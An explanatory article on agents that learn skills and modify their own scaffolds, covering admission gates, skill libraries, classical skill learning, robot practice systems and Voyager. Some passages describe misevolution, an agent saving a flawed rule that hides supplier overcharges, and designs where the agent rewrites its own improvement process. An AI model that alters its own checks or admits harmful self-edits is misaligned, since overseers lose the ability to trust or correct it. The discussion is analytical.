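# Agents that learn skills and modify their own scaffolds

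## What does it mean for an agent to learn skills or change its own scaffold?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task ends. Many agents start every task in the same condition. Others draw on their experience to write down a procedure that worked, build a small tool for later use, or revise the instructions and code they run on. Researchers call these agents self-improving or self-evolving. The change may be a one-line note in a file or a rewrite of the agent's source code, and sometimes it includes the language model itself.

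### The model and the loop around it

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The model works on tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. A program converts the input text (the prompt) into tokens and converts the model's output tokens back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. Nothing from one call carries over to the next. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a model on its own as having no memory and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

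An agent calls a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After each tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model returns a message without a tool request. Each round makes the prompt longer, so a long task can fill the context window. To prevent this, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length, a step called compaction.

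The scaffold is everything in this arrangement except the model, including the prompts, tools, memory, skills and control code. Many papers from 2026 call it the harness, but usage has not settled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, remembered material) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for discussing self-improving agents, since they may change any part of the scaffold.

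Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. An agent can therefore get better or worse while its model stays the same.

### The parts that can change

An agent might reconcile a small company's invoices each month by checking every supplier's invoice against the payments in the bank records. In the first month it has only general instructions, so it works out by trial and error how to read the bank's export file. It also finds that the company settled three invoices from one supplier with a single transfer. The company's accountant reviews the result and corrects one mistake, a credit note that the agent had listed as an unpaid invoice.

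Several things from that month are worth keeping, and they belong in different parts of the agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can change, and the table applies this division to the invoice agent.

| Part | What it covers | What the invoice agent could save |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights of the language model | New weights, after training on the corrected matches |
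| Memory | Past experience that the agent can consult | A note that the company pays this supplier's invoices together |
| Tools | Programs that the agent can call | A script that reads the bank's export file |
| Workflow | The order of the steps and the division of work | A new step that subtracts credit notes before matching begins |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold differently, into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, so the agent's standing instructions have their own category.

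Shao and colleagues write the change itself as an equation:

*θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)*

Here *θ* (theta) is the agent's current configuration, meaning all four parts before the update. The trajectory, *τ* (tau), is the record of one attempt at a task: the starting situation, the agent's first action, the situation that followed, and so on to the end. The feedback, *r*, may come from the environment or from the agent's own critique of its work. For the invoice agent, it would include the accountant's correction. The function *f* turns these three inputs into a new configuration, *θ′*, which may differ from the old one in one part or several. The agent then attempts the next task with the new configuration, and *f* runs again on the resulting trajectory and feedback.

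In the example, the old configuration is an agent with general instructions, and the new one is the same agent plus a script, a note and an extra step. If *f* changes nothing, the agent will have to work out again in the second month how to read the bank's file.

In the equation, the procedure *f* receives only *τ* and *r*, which may not reflect how the task actually went. If the accountant overlooks a duplicate payment that the agent missed, the attempt counts as a success, and the agent may save the faulty method. Designers look for the *f* that yields the greatest total utility over a series of tasks, and Shao and colleagues note that utility is typically a function of performance. The total doesn't include safety unless someone adds it, which is one reason they study misevolution, harmful change caused by an agent's own process of improvement.

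### What makes something a skill

A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can retrieve and follow or run in later tasks. It can be stored in several forms, so it does not correspond to a single row of the table. The invoice agent could save its method as a script, as written instructions or, through training, in the model's weights. It could also put the script and the instructions in one folder, as the widely used SKILL.md format does. Ren and colleagues therefore define a skill by the change it makes to the agent and treat where it is stored as a separate question.

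*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, distinguishes skills from tools by where they came from and who maintains them. A tool usually comes from outside, and the agent chooses when to call it but doesn't write or revise it. The same Python function counts as a skill if the agent proposed it, tested it, and maintains it. On this view, a bank's export program is a tool, and a script that the agent wrote to read the export is a skill.

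Li describes a seven-field record for a skill that can change over time. Four fields would be enough for a skill that never changed: when it applies, what to do, when to stop, and how to call it. For the invoice agent, these might be "at month's end, when a new bank export arrives", the matching procedure, "when every invoice has a match or appears on a list of exceptions", and a name with the two input files. The other three cover how the agent can revise the skill, what check is available for a revision, and which earlier version the current one replaces.

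### The cycle of change

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) describes the process briefly. A proposer writes candidate prompts, skills or memories, and a selection step keeps the ones that score higher. Li describes it in more detail, with eight stages, most of which appear in the invoice example.

The cycle starts when the agent acts and produces a trajectory. Failures and people's edits to the agent's work can be as useful as successes. A language model, often the same one that did the task, then reads the trajectory and proposes a change. After the first month, it might draft a procedure that runs the script on the export file, subtracts credit notes, matches single payments, looks for payments that equal the sum of several invoices, and lists whatever remains.

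Next, a verifier judges the proposal, and the agent keeps it only if it passes a test called the admission gate. For a script, the verifier can be an ordinary software test that runs the script on the bank's file and compares the totals. Written advice is harder to check, because usually the only way is to see whether the agent does better with it than without it. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and objective but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and need calibration against human judgement. People give the most trustworthy verdicts but are slow and expensive.

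A bad proposal can look good at this point. Suppose every small mismatch in the first month was a bank fee, and the agent drafts the rule "ignore differences of less than 20 euros". The rule reproduces the accountant's answers for that month perfectly, but it would also hide a supplier who overcharges by 15 euros. A gate that replays only the first month's invoices will admit the rule. A gate that uses held-out tasks, such as invoices from earlier months that weren't used to draft the rule, might catch it if those months contain an overcharge. Li calls the boundary between candidates and admitted skills the most important in the cycle, since agents can easily produce plausible candidates and the library gets better only if the gate filters them.

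A skill that passes the gate goes into a skill library, a collection with a way to find the right item. The model has no memory between calls, so a written skill affects later work only if the scaffold finds it and puts it into the context window. A script has to appear among the tools that the agent can call. The scaffold may retrieve skills by comparing the new task with each skill's description, which is easy with five skills and much harder with five thousand.

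Finally, the library needs maintenance. In the seventh month, the bank may change its file format and break the script. By then the agent may also have three overlapping notes about the same supplier. Li names ten library operations, including adding a skill, refining one without changing how to call it, merging duplicates, splitting a skill that does too much, pruning one that no longer helps, and reranking skills so that retrieval favours different ones. Few systems can do all ten, and many do little beyond adding skills.

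The two remaining stages in Li's account are outside this loop. One moves skills into weights or to other agents, and the other records where each skill came from and how to undo it. The order of the loop is not strict, since a system may alternate between proposal and check many times before it stores anything.

### Temporary corrections and lasting changes

Agents often correct themselves without learning anything that lasts. The invoice agent may run a command with the date in the wrong format, read the error message and try again with the right one. The correction exists only as text in the context window, which is discarded when the task ends, so the agent can make the same mistake next month.

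Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's configuration (its weights and scaffold) from its execution state, the plans and working notes that it discards or resets when a task is over. They count only durable changes to the configuration as self-improvement. Hugging Face similarly distinguishes short-term memory, which stays in the context window during a single run, from long-term memory, which is stored outside the model until the scaffold retrieves it. Compaction is temporary, even though it rewrites the agent's notes, because the shortened conversation is used only to continue the original one.

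If the agent instead writes the correct date format into a file that the scaffold loads every month, it has made a self-edit, a lasting change to its own scaffold or weights. A self-edit can still be reversed, and Ren and colleagues explicitly allow for updates that a system later undoes. A wrong guess in the context window spoils one month's reconciliation, but if the agent saves that guess to a file, it can spoil every month's until somebody finds it.

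Some agents deployed in 2026 make lasting changes of this sort. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported in May that agents on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, could review past work and store useful memories for later tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* listed memory as a public beta and this review process, called "dreaming", as a research preview. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for other companies' software, offers developers an experimental example of an agent that edits its own harness code.

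### Changing the scaffold and changing the weights

Both kinds of change can last. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and costly, with stable effects across everything the model does. Scaffold updates are faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context. The accountant can find the rule about 20-euro differences in the invoice agent's instructions and delete it, but could not do that if training had put the same habit into the weights. Li notes that one can examine skills stored in weights only by testing how the model behaves, and can move them only between compatible models. Written instructions work, in principle, with any model that can read them.

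Instructions stored in the scaffold also have drawbacks. They take up room in the context window each time the agent uses them, and unlike behavior trained into the weights, they have no effect when retrieval fails to find them.

Adding a tool also differs in theory from training the weights. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through reward, normally assumes a fixed set of possible actions and a fixed way of representing the situation. Training the weights fits that assumption, but Ren and colleagues point out that a new tool breaks it by giving the agent an action it did not have before.

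Some systems change both the model's weights and its harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that develops these together with the solutions to tasks. Researchers studying such a system have to work out which of the changes produced a gain.

### What does the improving

In Shao and colleagues' equation, *f* is not one of the four parts that change, and in practice it stays fixed in many self-improving agents. Researchers write a program that collects trajectories, has a model propose a better prompt or a new skill, tests the result and keeps the version that performs best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the field, observes that this code stays the same while the agent learns, which limits how the agent can improve. For example, if the company's software prompts the invoice agent to list five lessons at the end of every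 month, the agent may become very good at invoices, but it will keep listing five lessons even if a different number would work better.

Alternatively, *f* can be part of what changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the system, in one editable program. The meta agent can therefore rewrite itself along with everything else. An invoice agent with this design could notice that its lessons are too vague to help and change how it writes them. Ren and colleagues describe the same loop in terms of skills. Most skills act on the world, but some act on the agent, such as a procedure for writing new tools. An agent that revises such a procedure is improving the way it improves itself.

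Many systems fall in between. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts harnesses that human engineers revise, harnesses that a stronger outside agent revises, and its own approach, in which the agent's own model proposes edits while running under the current harness. An accepted edit can therefore affect how the model drafts the next one. The weights, the evaluator and the rule for accepting edits stay fixed, so the agent edits its own scaffold but cannot lower the standard its edits must meet.

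People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" without distinguishing these cases. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserves it for systems whose gains make them better at producing further gains, and stresses that repeated optimisation does not establish this. If an invoice agent's error rate falls every month for a year, showing recursion would still require evidence that its earlier updates made the later ones better. The falling error rate is not enough, because a fixed program that adds one useful note a month would produce the same curve.

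## How did machines learn reusable skills before language models, and how do robots do it now?

Programs that save and reuse procedures have existed for more than fifty years. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described one for a mobile robot that pushed boxes from room to room at the Stanford Research Institute.

### Stored plans

The robot's planner, STRIPS, used descriptions of the robot's actions that listed the conditions each action needed and the facts it made true or false. To plan how to fetch a box from the next room, STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. The robot could push the box through the door only from the box's room, so it had to go there first. The plan had two steps and named one box, one door and two rooms. Fikes and colleagues added a procedure that replaced these names with parameters, so that the plan could work for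 other boxes and rooms. STRIPS could then use the whole plan, called a macro-operator, as one step of a longer plan.

STRIPS stored each plan in a table that showed which facts every step relied on and which earlier step supplied them, so it could extract part of a plan together with its conditions. In a hypothetical example, the robot pushes a box under a window, climbs up to close the window and then turns off a light. If a later task is to close a different window and lock a door, STRIPS can reuse the window part alone. The table also helped the program supervising the robot handle unexpected events, such as finding another box already under the window, in which case it could use that box and carry on.

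Soar, a general architecture for building intelligent agents, saves smaller pieces of reasoning. Its knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules. When these rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and works on the problem in a subgoal. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains how a process called chunking combines the rules that fired in the subgoal into a new rule. The next time the situation arises, the new rule supplies the result, so the impasse doesn't occur. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), a Soar agent uses chunking to learn how to carry out unfamiliar verbs.

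STRIPS and Soar start from actions that people have programmed. Reinforcement learning let machines learn the behaviour itself by trial and error.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include behaviour that lasts for some time. They called such a behaviour an option. It has three parts:

*o = (I, π, β)*

The starting condition, *I*, is the set of situations in which the agent may begin the option. The policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action while the option runs. The stopping condition, *β*, gives the probability that the option ends in a given situation. For opening a door, *I* contains every situation with a closed door within reach, *π* controls the reaching, grasping and turning, and *β* is 1 once the door is open and 0 before that. These three parts correspond to the first three fields of Li's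 record for a skill that never changes.

Options can shorten planning. Suppose a robot is 12 moves from its charger and can move in four directions. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of 12 moves. Now suppose each room has two exits, the robot has an option for walking to each one, and the charger is at the third exit along the route. The planner then has only 2³ = 8 sequences of options to compare. It needs to know where each option ends and how many moves it takes, but can ignore the individual moves. Practical planners don't list every sequence, but they also benefit from having fewer decisions to search.

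The saving disappears if the options don't suit the task. If the charger is in the middle of a room, the exit options can't reach it, so the planner must also consider single moves. This gives it six choices at each decision instead of four.

In skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, an agent learns options backwards from a goal. It first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, then uses its successes and failures to learn where that option works. This region becomes the target for another option, and so on until the chain reaches the agent's usual starting point.

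Option-critic, a 2017 method by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, needs no such subgoals. It learns the options' policies, their stopping conditions and how to choose among them together, adjusting all three to increase reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. However, reward alone does little to keep the options distinct or long. Training can produce one option that does the entire task, or options that stop after every step, so that the agent is again choosing single actions.

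Option-critic also lets every option start anywhere. In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) observed that much research on discovering options had ignored the starting condition because it is hard to learn from data. They proposed generalizing it to an interest function, which works with learned approximations such as neural networks.

### Skills without a task

Other researchers removed the task altogether. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), usually shortened to DIAYN, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had an agent learn a set of skills without any external reward. Before each episode, the program draws a skill number at random and gives it to the policy along with the current state. Training maximises

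*F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)*

where *S* is the state, *A* the action and *Z* the skill number.

- *I(S; Z)* is the mutual information between states and skills, or how much the state reveals about which skill is running. It is high when different skills lead to different places.
- *H[A | S]* is the entropy of the actions in a given state, meaning how unpredictable they are. It encourages varied behaviour.
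- *I(A; Z | S)* is how much the action reveals about the skill once the state is known. Subtracting it means that skills can't earn credit for movements that have no effect on the state.

In practice, a second neural network, the discriminator, predicts the skill from the state. The agent's reward is log *q(z | s)* − log *p(z)*, where *q(z | s)* is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill *z* in state *s*, and *p(z)* is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, a probability of 0.8 for the correct one gives a reward of log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the discriminator does no better than chance, it assigns the correct skill a probability of 0.25, and the reward is zero.

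Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run and flip, although nobody had specified those behaviours. The skills were often hard to use, though, because the objective rewards skills that the discriminator can tell apart, however little they differ. Two slightly different ways of standing still can score as well as walking to opposite ends of a room. The objective also doesn't favour skills that anybody needs. The skills come as a numbered list without descriptions, so an agent with a task still has to find out what each one does. Eysenbach and colleagues got better results on a navigation task with a simulated four-legged robot by restricting the discriminator to the body's position, which meant specifying in advance what sort of difference mattered.

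### Building a library by compression

DreamCoder, published by Kevin Ellis and colleagues in 2021, stores skills as pieces of code and has a clear test of whether each is worth keeping. It alternates between solving problems and compressing the solutions. To solve a problem, it searches for a program that produces the right outputs for a set of examples, with a neural network guiding which pieces of code it tries.

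In the compression phase, DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that recur. It adds a fragment to the library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. Suppose a fragment of six symbols appears in five programs, for a total of 30. A definition of seven symbols plus five calls of one symbol each takes up only 12, so DreamCoder adds the fragment. If only one program used it, adding it would increase the total from six symbols to eight, so DreamCoder would leave it out.

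DreamCoder then trains the neural network on its past solutions and on "dreams", which are random programs written with the new library. Programs that were too long to find in one round can be short enough in the next. On list-processing problems, it learned a function for the largest element, used that to build one for the *n*th largest, and used that second function to sort a list. The method depends on problems whose solutions a computer can check exactly.

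### Catastrophic forgetting

DreamCoder can add a function to its library without changing the existing ones, but a neural network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights, so new training can destroy old abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 by training a network on sums that included a one and then on sums that included a two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is an extreme case of negative backward transfer. It happens because training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, including weights that earlier tasks depend on.

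The simplest remedy, replay, mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training, so the system has to store them and keep training on them. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, instead makes important weights harder to change:

*L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²*

Here *L_new* is the error on the new task, *θᵢ\** is the value of weight *i* after the old task, and *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. A larger *λ* protects old abilities better but leaves less freedom to learn. Progressive neural networks, from 2016, avoid this trade-off by freezing the old network and adding a new one for each task. This prevents forgetting, but the model grows with every task.

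Robotics researchers later studied forgetting in robots that learn from demonstrations of one task after another. LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark for this problem, has 130 simulated manipulation tasks. In its experiments, training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting helped robots learn new tasks better than the lifelong-learning methods tested. LOTUS, published in 2024, divides demonstrations into recurring segments and trains a separate policy for each kind of segment. New demonstrations can update an existing skill or create another, and a controller chooses which skill to use.

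### From choosing skills to writing them

Language models gave robots a way to connect instructions with skills. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, multiplies two estimates for each skill a robot already has. A language model estimates how useful the skill would be as the next step, and a learned value function estimates the chance that it would succeed from the robot's current position. If someone asks for help with a spill and no sponge is in reach, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "find a sponge" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot would look for a sponge first.

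SayCan could only choose from a fixed list of skills. In Code as Policies, another Google project from that year, the language model wrote programs that called functions for perception and control. The programs could contain loops and conditions, and a later system could save them for reuse.

BOSS (2023) started with trained skills, used a language model to suggest which to practise in sequence, and added successful sequences to its library. Lifelong Robot Library Learning (2024) resembled DreamCoder more closely, because the robot explored in simulation with human guidance and a language model condensed the resulting code into new skills. Voyager had already built a similar library of code in Minecraft.

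### Robots that practise in 2026

Four projects published between June and October 2026 used coding agents to improve robot behavior, and all four tested the results on real robots. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) had agents debug robot programs and save the repairs that worked. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) used practice in simulation to revise a skill library and the prompt of the agent that uses it. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge et al., 2026) let agents invent their own practice tasks. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) had agents develop control programs and training methods on real robots.

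| Project | In simulation | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 99% over 80 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 of 60 trials with skills, 33 of 60 without; three tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.0% over 22 tasks | 30 of 30 trials; three tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43.8% over 60 tasks | 31 of 80 trials with skills, 24 of 80 without; two tasks |
| Xiao and colleagues | All three agents solved a block-pushing task | 99% with eight retries allowed |

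The projects used different tasks and models, so the rows don't rank the methods.

In one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. A log of every perception and movement call showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but its chosen stopping point fell inside the safety margin around the table. The agent wrote a routine that tried other directions, then saved the general repair along with the error that signals when to use it. A repair enters the library only after a second agent reproduces its success.

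The 99% result depends heavily on the language model. On ten tasks with rearranged objects, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5, and these runs started with an empty skill library. Better evidence that the library helps comes from longer, unseen tasks, where the agent could write only one program per task and could not debug it. Success rose as the library grew, reaching 31%, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent with a fixed skill library.

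Skills from simulation also helped on a real two-armed robot, although it had a different body and different control functions. With the skills, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and the agent used about a tenth as many tokens to reach a working program. Successes on a drawer task rose from 0 to 11. The robot placed a bowl on a plate in all 20 attempts with or without the skills. The researchers picked the relevant skill for each task, so this doesn't test whether an agent could find it in a large library.

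The system built by Wang and colleagues succeeded in 28.6% of trials after its first round of practice and 95.0% after its fifteenth. The trials used the tasks it had practised, with objects in new positions. Its admission gate accepted a revision only if average success rose and no task dropped by more than one success out of five test attempts. The largest improvement in a single round, from 43.2% to 73.6%, came from a new prompt, without changes to any skill. The prompt encouraged the agent to act on the information it had instead of repeatedly requesting more observations.

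Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the library separately. With the model and prompt fixed, a revised library raised the number of successes on four tasks from 26 to 37 out of 40. One repair was to a lifting skill that reported its 6 cm target as the distance lifted, although objects rose only about 5 cm. The new version measured the actual movement.

Zhang and colleagues returned to the problem of learning without a task. Their agent describes practice tasks in words and scores them by multiplying novelty by difficulty. Novelty is higher for combinations of objects and skills that the agent has rarely tried. The difficulty term is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average success rate of the skills involved. It equals 1 when *r* is 0.5 and falls to 0.36 when *r* is 0.9, so it favors tasks whose skills succeed about half the time. The skills the agent learns are functions with written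 descriptions, unlike DIAYN's numbered skills.

When Zhang and colleagues gave these functions to CaP-Agent0, its success rate in simulation rose from 23.2% to 32.3%. Functions learned from randomly chosen practice tasks raised it only to 24.7%, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters. On the real robot, the gain was seven more successes in 80 trials, which could be due to chance.

The 99% success rate reported by Xiao and colleagues includes recovery from failed attempts, so it is not the success rate on the first try. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99% within eight tries. These retries were not independent, since the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong. Their block-pushing experiment also shows the limits of simulation, because all three coding agents solved the simulated version but two of them failed on the real one.

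*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) found that skills help when they add something the agent can't already do, but that fixed workflows can hold back a model that controls the robot well by itself, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Was the skill wrong, or did the agent fail to follow it?

When a robot fails, the agent has to decide whether to change the skill. Suppose a skill includes an instruction to open a cabinet before putting a cup inside, but the robot tries to put the cup through the closed door. The instruction was right, but the robot didn't follow it. An agent that attributes every failure to the skill might rewrite the instruction and make the next attempt worse.

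In *EmbodiSkill* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each attempt with the current skill. After a success, it can propose something new or a better way of doing an existing step. After a failure, it must decide whether the skill was defective or was executed badly. Defects are corrected in the skill's main text, while execution lapses only lead to a reminder in an appendix.

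They tested this on 134 simulated household tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B to act and GPT-5.2 to revise the skill. The agent succeeded on 61.2% of tasks without a skill, 73.1% with the initial skill, 78.4% when GPT-5.2 revised the skill without making these distinctions, and 93.3% when it made them. The distinctions helped much less when Gemini 3 Flash did the revisions. The full method then scored 87.3% and the simpler one 85.8%, a difference of two tasks. The method does not independently check whether the model's diagnosis of a failure is correct.

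Wang and colleagues also run a second agent in the simulator, with the same model and skills as the first but with access to the exact positions of all objects. If it succeeds where the first agent fails, the skills are adequate and the problem is probably in what the first agent saw or decided. If both fail, the most likely cause is the skill itself. Another agent compares the two attempts using video frames and logs. After five rounds of practice, the system with both added agents succeeded in 78.2% of trials, and removing either one reduced this to about 51%. A real robot would not have the exact object positions that the second agent relies on.

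### Costly trials and changing bodies

Physical skills can also fail partway, and information about the failure may arrive late or be incomplete. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) therefore has each skill report its progress, the type of failure, its confidence and whether recovery is possible, as well as whether it succeeded.

Trials also take more work in the real world because someone has to put the objects back, while a simulator can reset a scene automatically. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra learn to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real robot over three attempts. The first ended after 51 minutes with the cube unsolved, and the other two succeeded. The average time per completed turn, including time spent on failed moves, fell from about 17 minutes to 3. A person still had to give initial guidance, scramble the cube and reset the scene between attempts.

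Xiao and colleagues automated the resetting and checking, after people helped set this up for each task. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn block pushing from about five hours to two. Token use rose much faster than the time fell, and each robot spent more time idle while its agent read about the others' work.

A robot's body also changes after it has learned a skill. A gripping routine that worked with new rubber pads may drop objects once the pads are smooth, even though its code is the same. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists wear, sensor drift, maintenance and hardware changes among the reasons a robot's performance can decline. It says a self-improving robot must keep track of its own body, including its calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors.

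Wang and colleagues calibrated their system to the physical robot once and then froze it for 30 trials, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform over months of use. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard benchmark for robots whose bodies and surroundings keep changing. They also argue that such robots need to forget some of what they have learned. For example, an adjustment for worn pads becomes a mistake once someone replaces the pads.

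## How do agents write, test and reuse their own code and tools?

Research on language-model agents that write their own tools usually starts from *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, without changing the model's weights. It stored what it learned as JavaScript functions in a skill library.

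Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players explore, gather materials and make better tools, moving from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

### How Voyager learns to make a shovel

At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 receives the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible, a description of the agent's surroundings and inventory, and a list of the tasks the agent has completed or failed. It then proposes a next task that shouldn't be too hard, such as crafting a stone shovel from one block of cobblestone and two sticks. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.

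GPT-4 then writes a function for the task. Its prompt contains ready-made control functions, such as those for mining a block and crafting an item, along with relevant programs from the library. It also includes an instruction to make the function generic, because later programs may reuse it. The early version of the shovel function mined cobblestone, put down a crafting table and tried to craft the shovel. The game returned a message that the agent was two sticks short and couldn't make sticks without two more planks. Voyager added this message to the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a new version that checks for sticks and planks first and cuts wood if needed.

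Some programs fail with a coding error instead. GPT-4 once wrote code to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after it got the error message.

A program can also run without errors but fail to complete the task, so a separate GPT-4 call acts as a critic. It compares the task with the agent's current state, judges whether the program succeeded, and suggests a fix if it didn't. If the agent still hasn't completed the task after four rounds of writing code, the curriculum switches to another task and may return to this one later.

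Once the critic accepts the shovel program, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description of it. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and Voyager stores the program under that embedding. Suppose the curriculum later sets the task of making an iron shovel. GPT-3.5 writes general advice on making one, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the advice and the latest game feedback. The stone-shovel program will probably be among them, which would let GPT-4 reuse its method of getting sticks.

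### How much the library added

Wang and colleagues adapted three existing agents to Minecraft to compare them with Voyager. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflections on failures, and AutoGPT splits a goal into smaller ones. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds and its first iron tool after 21, while AutoGPT needed 92 and 135. ReAct and Reflexion made no tools. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

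These comparisons are between whole systems, so Wang and colleagues also changed one part of Voyager at a time. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Removing the library made little difference early on but later caused progress to level off.

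In the most direct test of the library, Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory and attempted four new tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds each version needed, with successes out of three attempts in brackets.

| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without a library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
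| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | Never succeeded |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it, so the main benefit was speed. The library reduced the average number of rounds from about 30 to 19. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's programs, which suggests the programs are useful to agents other than the one that wrote them. Each task was attempted only three times, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

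### Did the interface or the model do the work?

Voyager read the state of the game as text, without images of the screen, and acted through Mineflayer, which *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes as an interface for controlling a Minecraft bot in JavaScript. One call to a mining or crafting function replaces many movements and clicks by a human player, so it's unclear how much of the skill was already built into the interface.

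The competing agents used the same software interface, so it doesn't explain Voyager's lead over them. But the interface supplied ready-made actions, so the results show only that Voyager learned to combine them. The interface is also why Wang and colleagues didn't compare Voyager with agents that work from screen pixels.

GPT-4's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft, and the curriculum was designed to use that knowledge. The version without a library had the same knowledge, so that knowledge can't explain why the library saved rounds. But that version still solved nearly all the new tasks, which suggests that success depended mostly on GPT-4's knowledge and the game's feedback. GPT-4 also made mistakes about the game, sometimes proposing a copper sword, which the game didn't have, or trying to burn cobblestone as fuel.

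Voyager therefore does not show whether an agent can build useful skills in a game that its model's training data doesn't cover. Researchers tested this in 2026 with agents that could change other parts of their scaffold besides a library of programs.

### Revising the scaffold during play

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, describe an agent that revises its scaffold while playing Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, two long role-playing games. Four parts of the scaffold can change:

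- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions
- the memory
- the skills
- the sub-agents, which are separate model calls with their own instructions for jobs such as planning a battle

The game interface and the basic editing functions stay fixed. The model's weights also stay fixed, except in a separate experiment that trained the model as well.

The agent starts with the picture on the screen, a text map of the visible area and the game's buttons. At regular intervals, a component called the Refiner, which runs on the same model, checks the recent trajectory for problems such as walking in circles or failed tool calls. It then revises each of the four parts. The game continues from the same point, so a revision can help with the obstacle that led to it.

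Karten and colleagues compared five versions.

| Version | Scaffold at the start | Does it change during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A generic prompt and the game interface | No |
| From scratch | The same as the minimal version | Yes |
| Frozen | Skills, memory and sub-agents from an earlier successful run | No |
| Updating | The same as the frozen version | Yes |
| Expert | Tools and instructions designed by people | No |

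Comparing "minimal" with "from scratch" measures the combined effect of all the changes. "Frozen" and "updating" start with the same scaffold, so comparing them isolates the effect of continuing to revise it.

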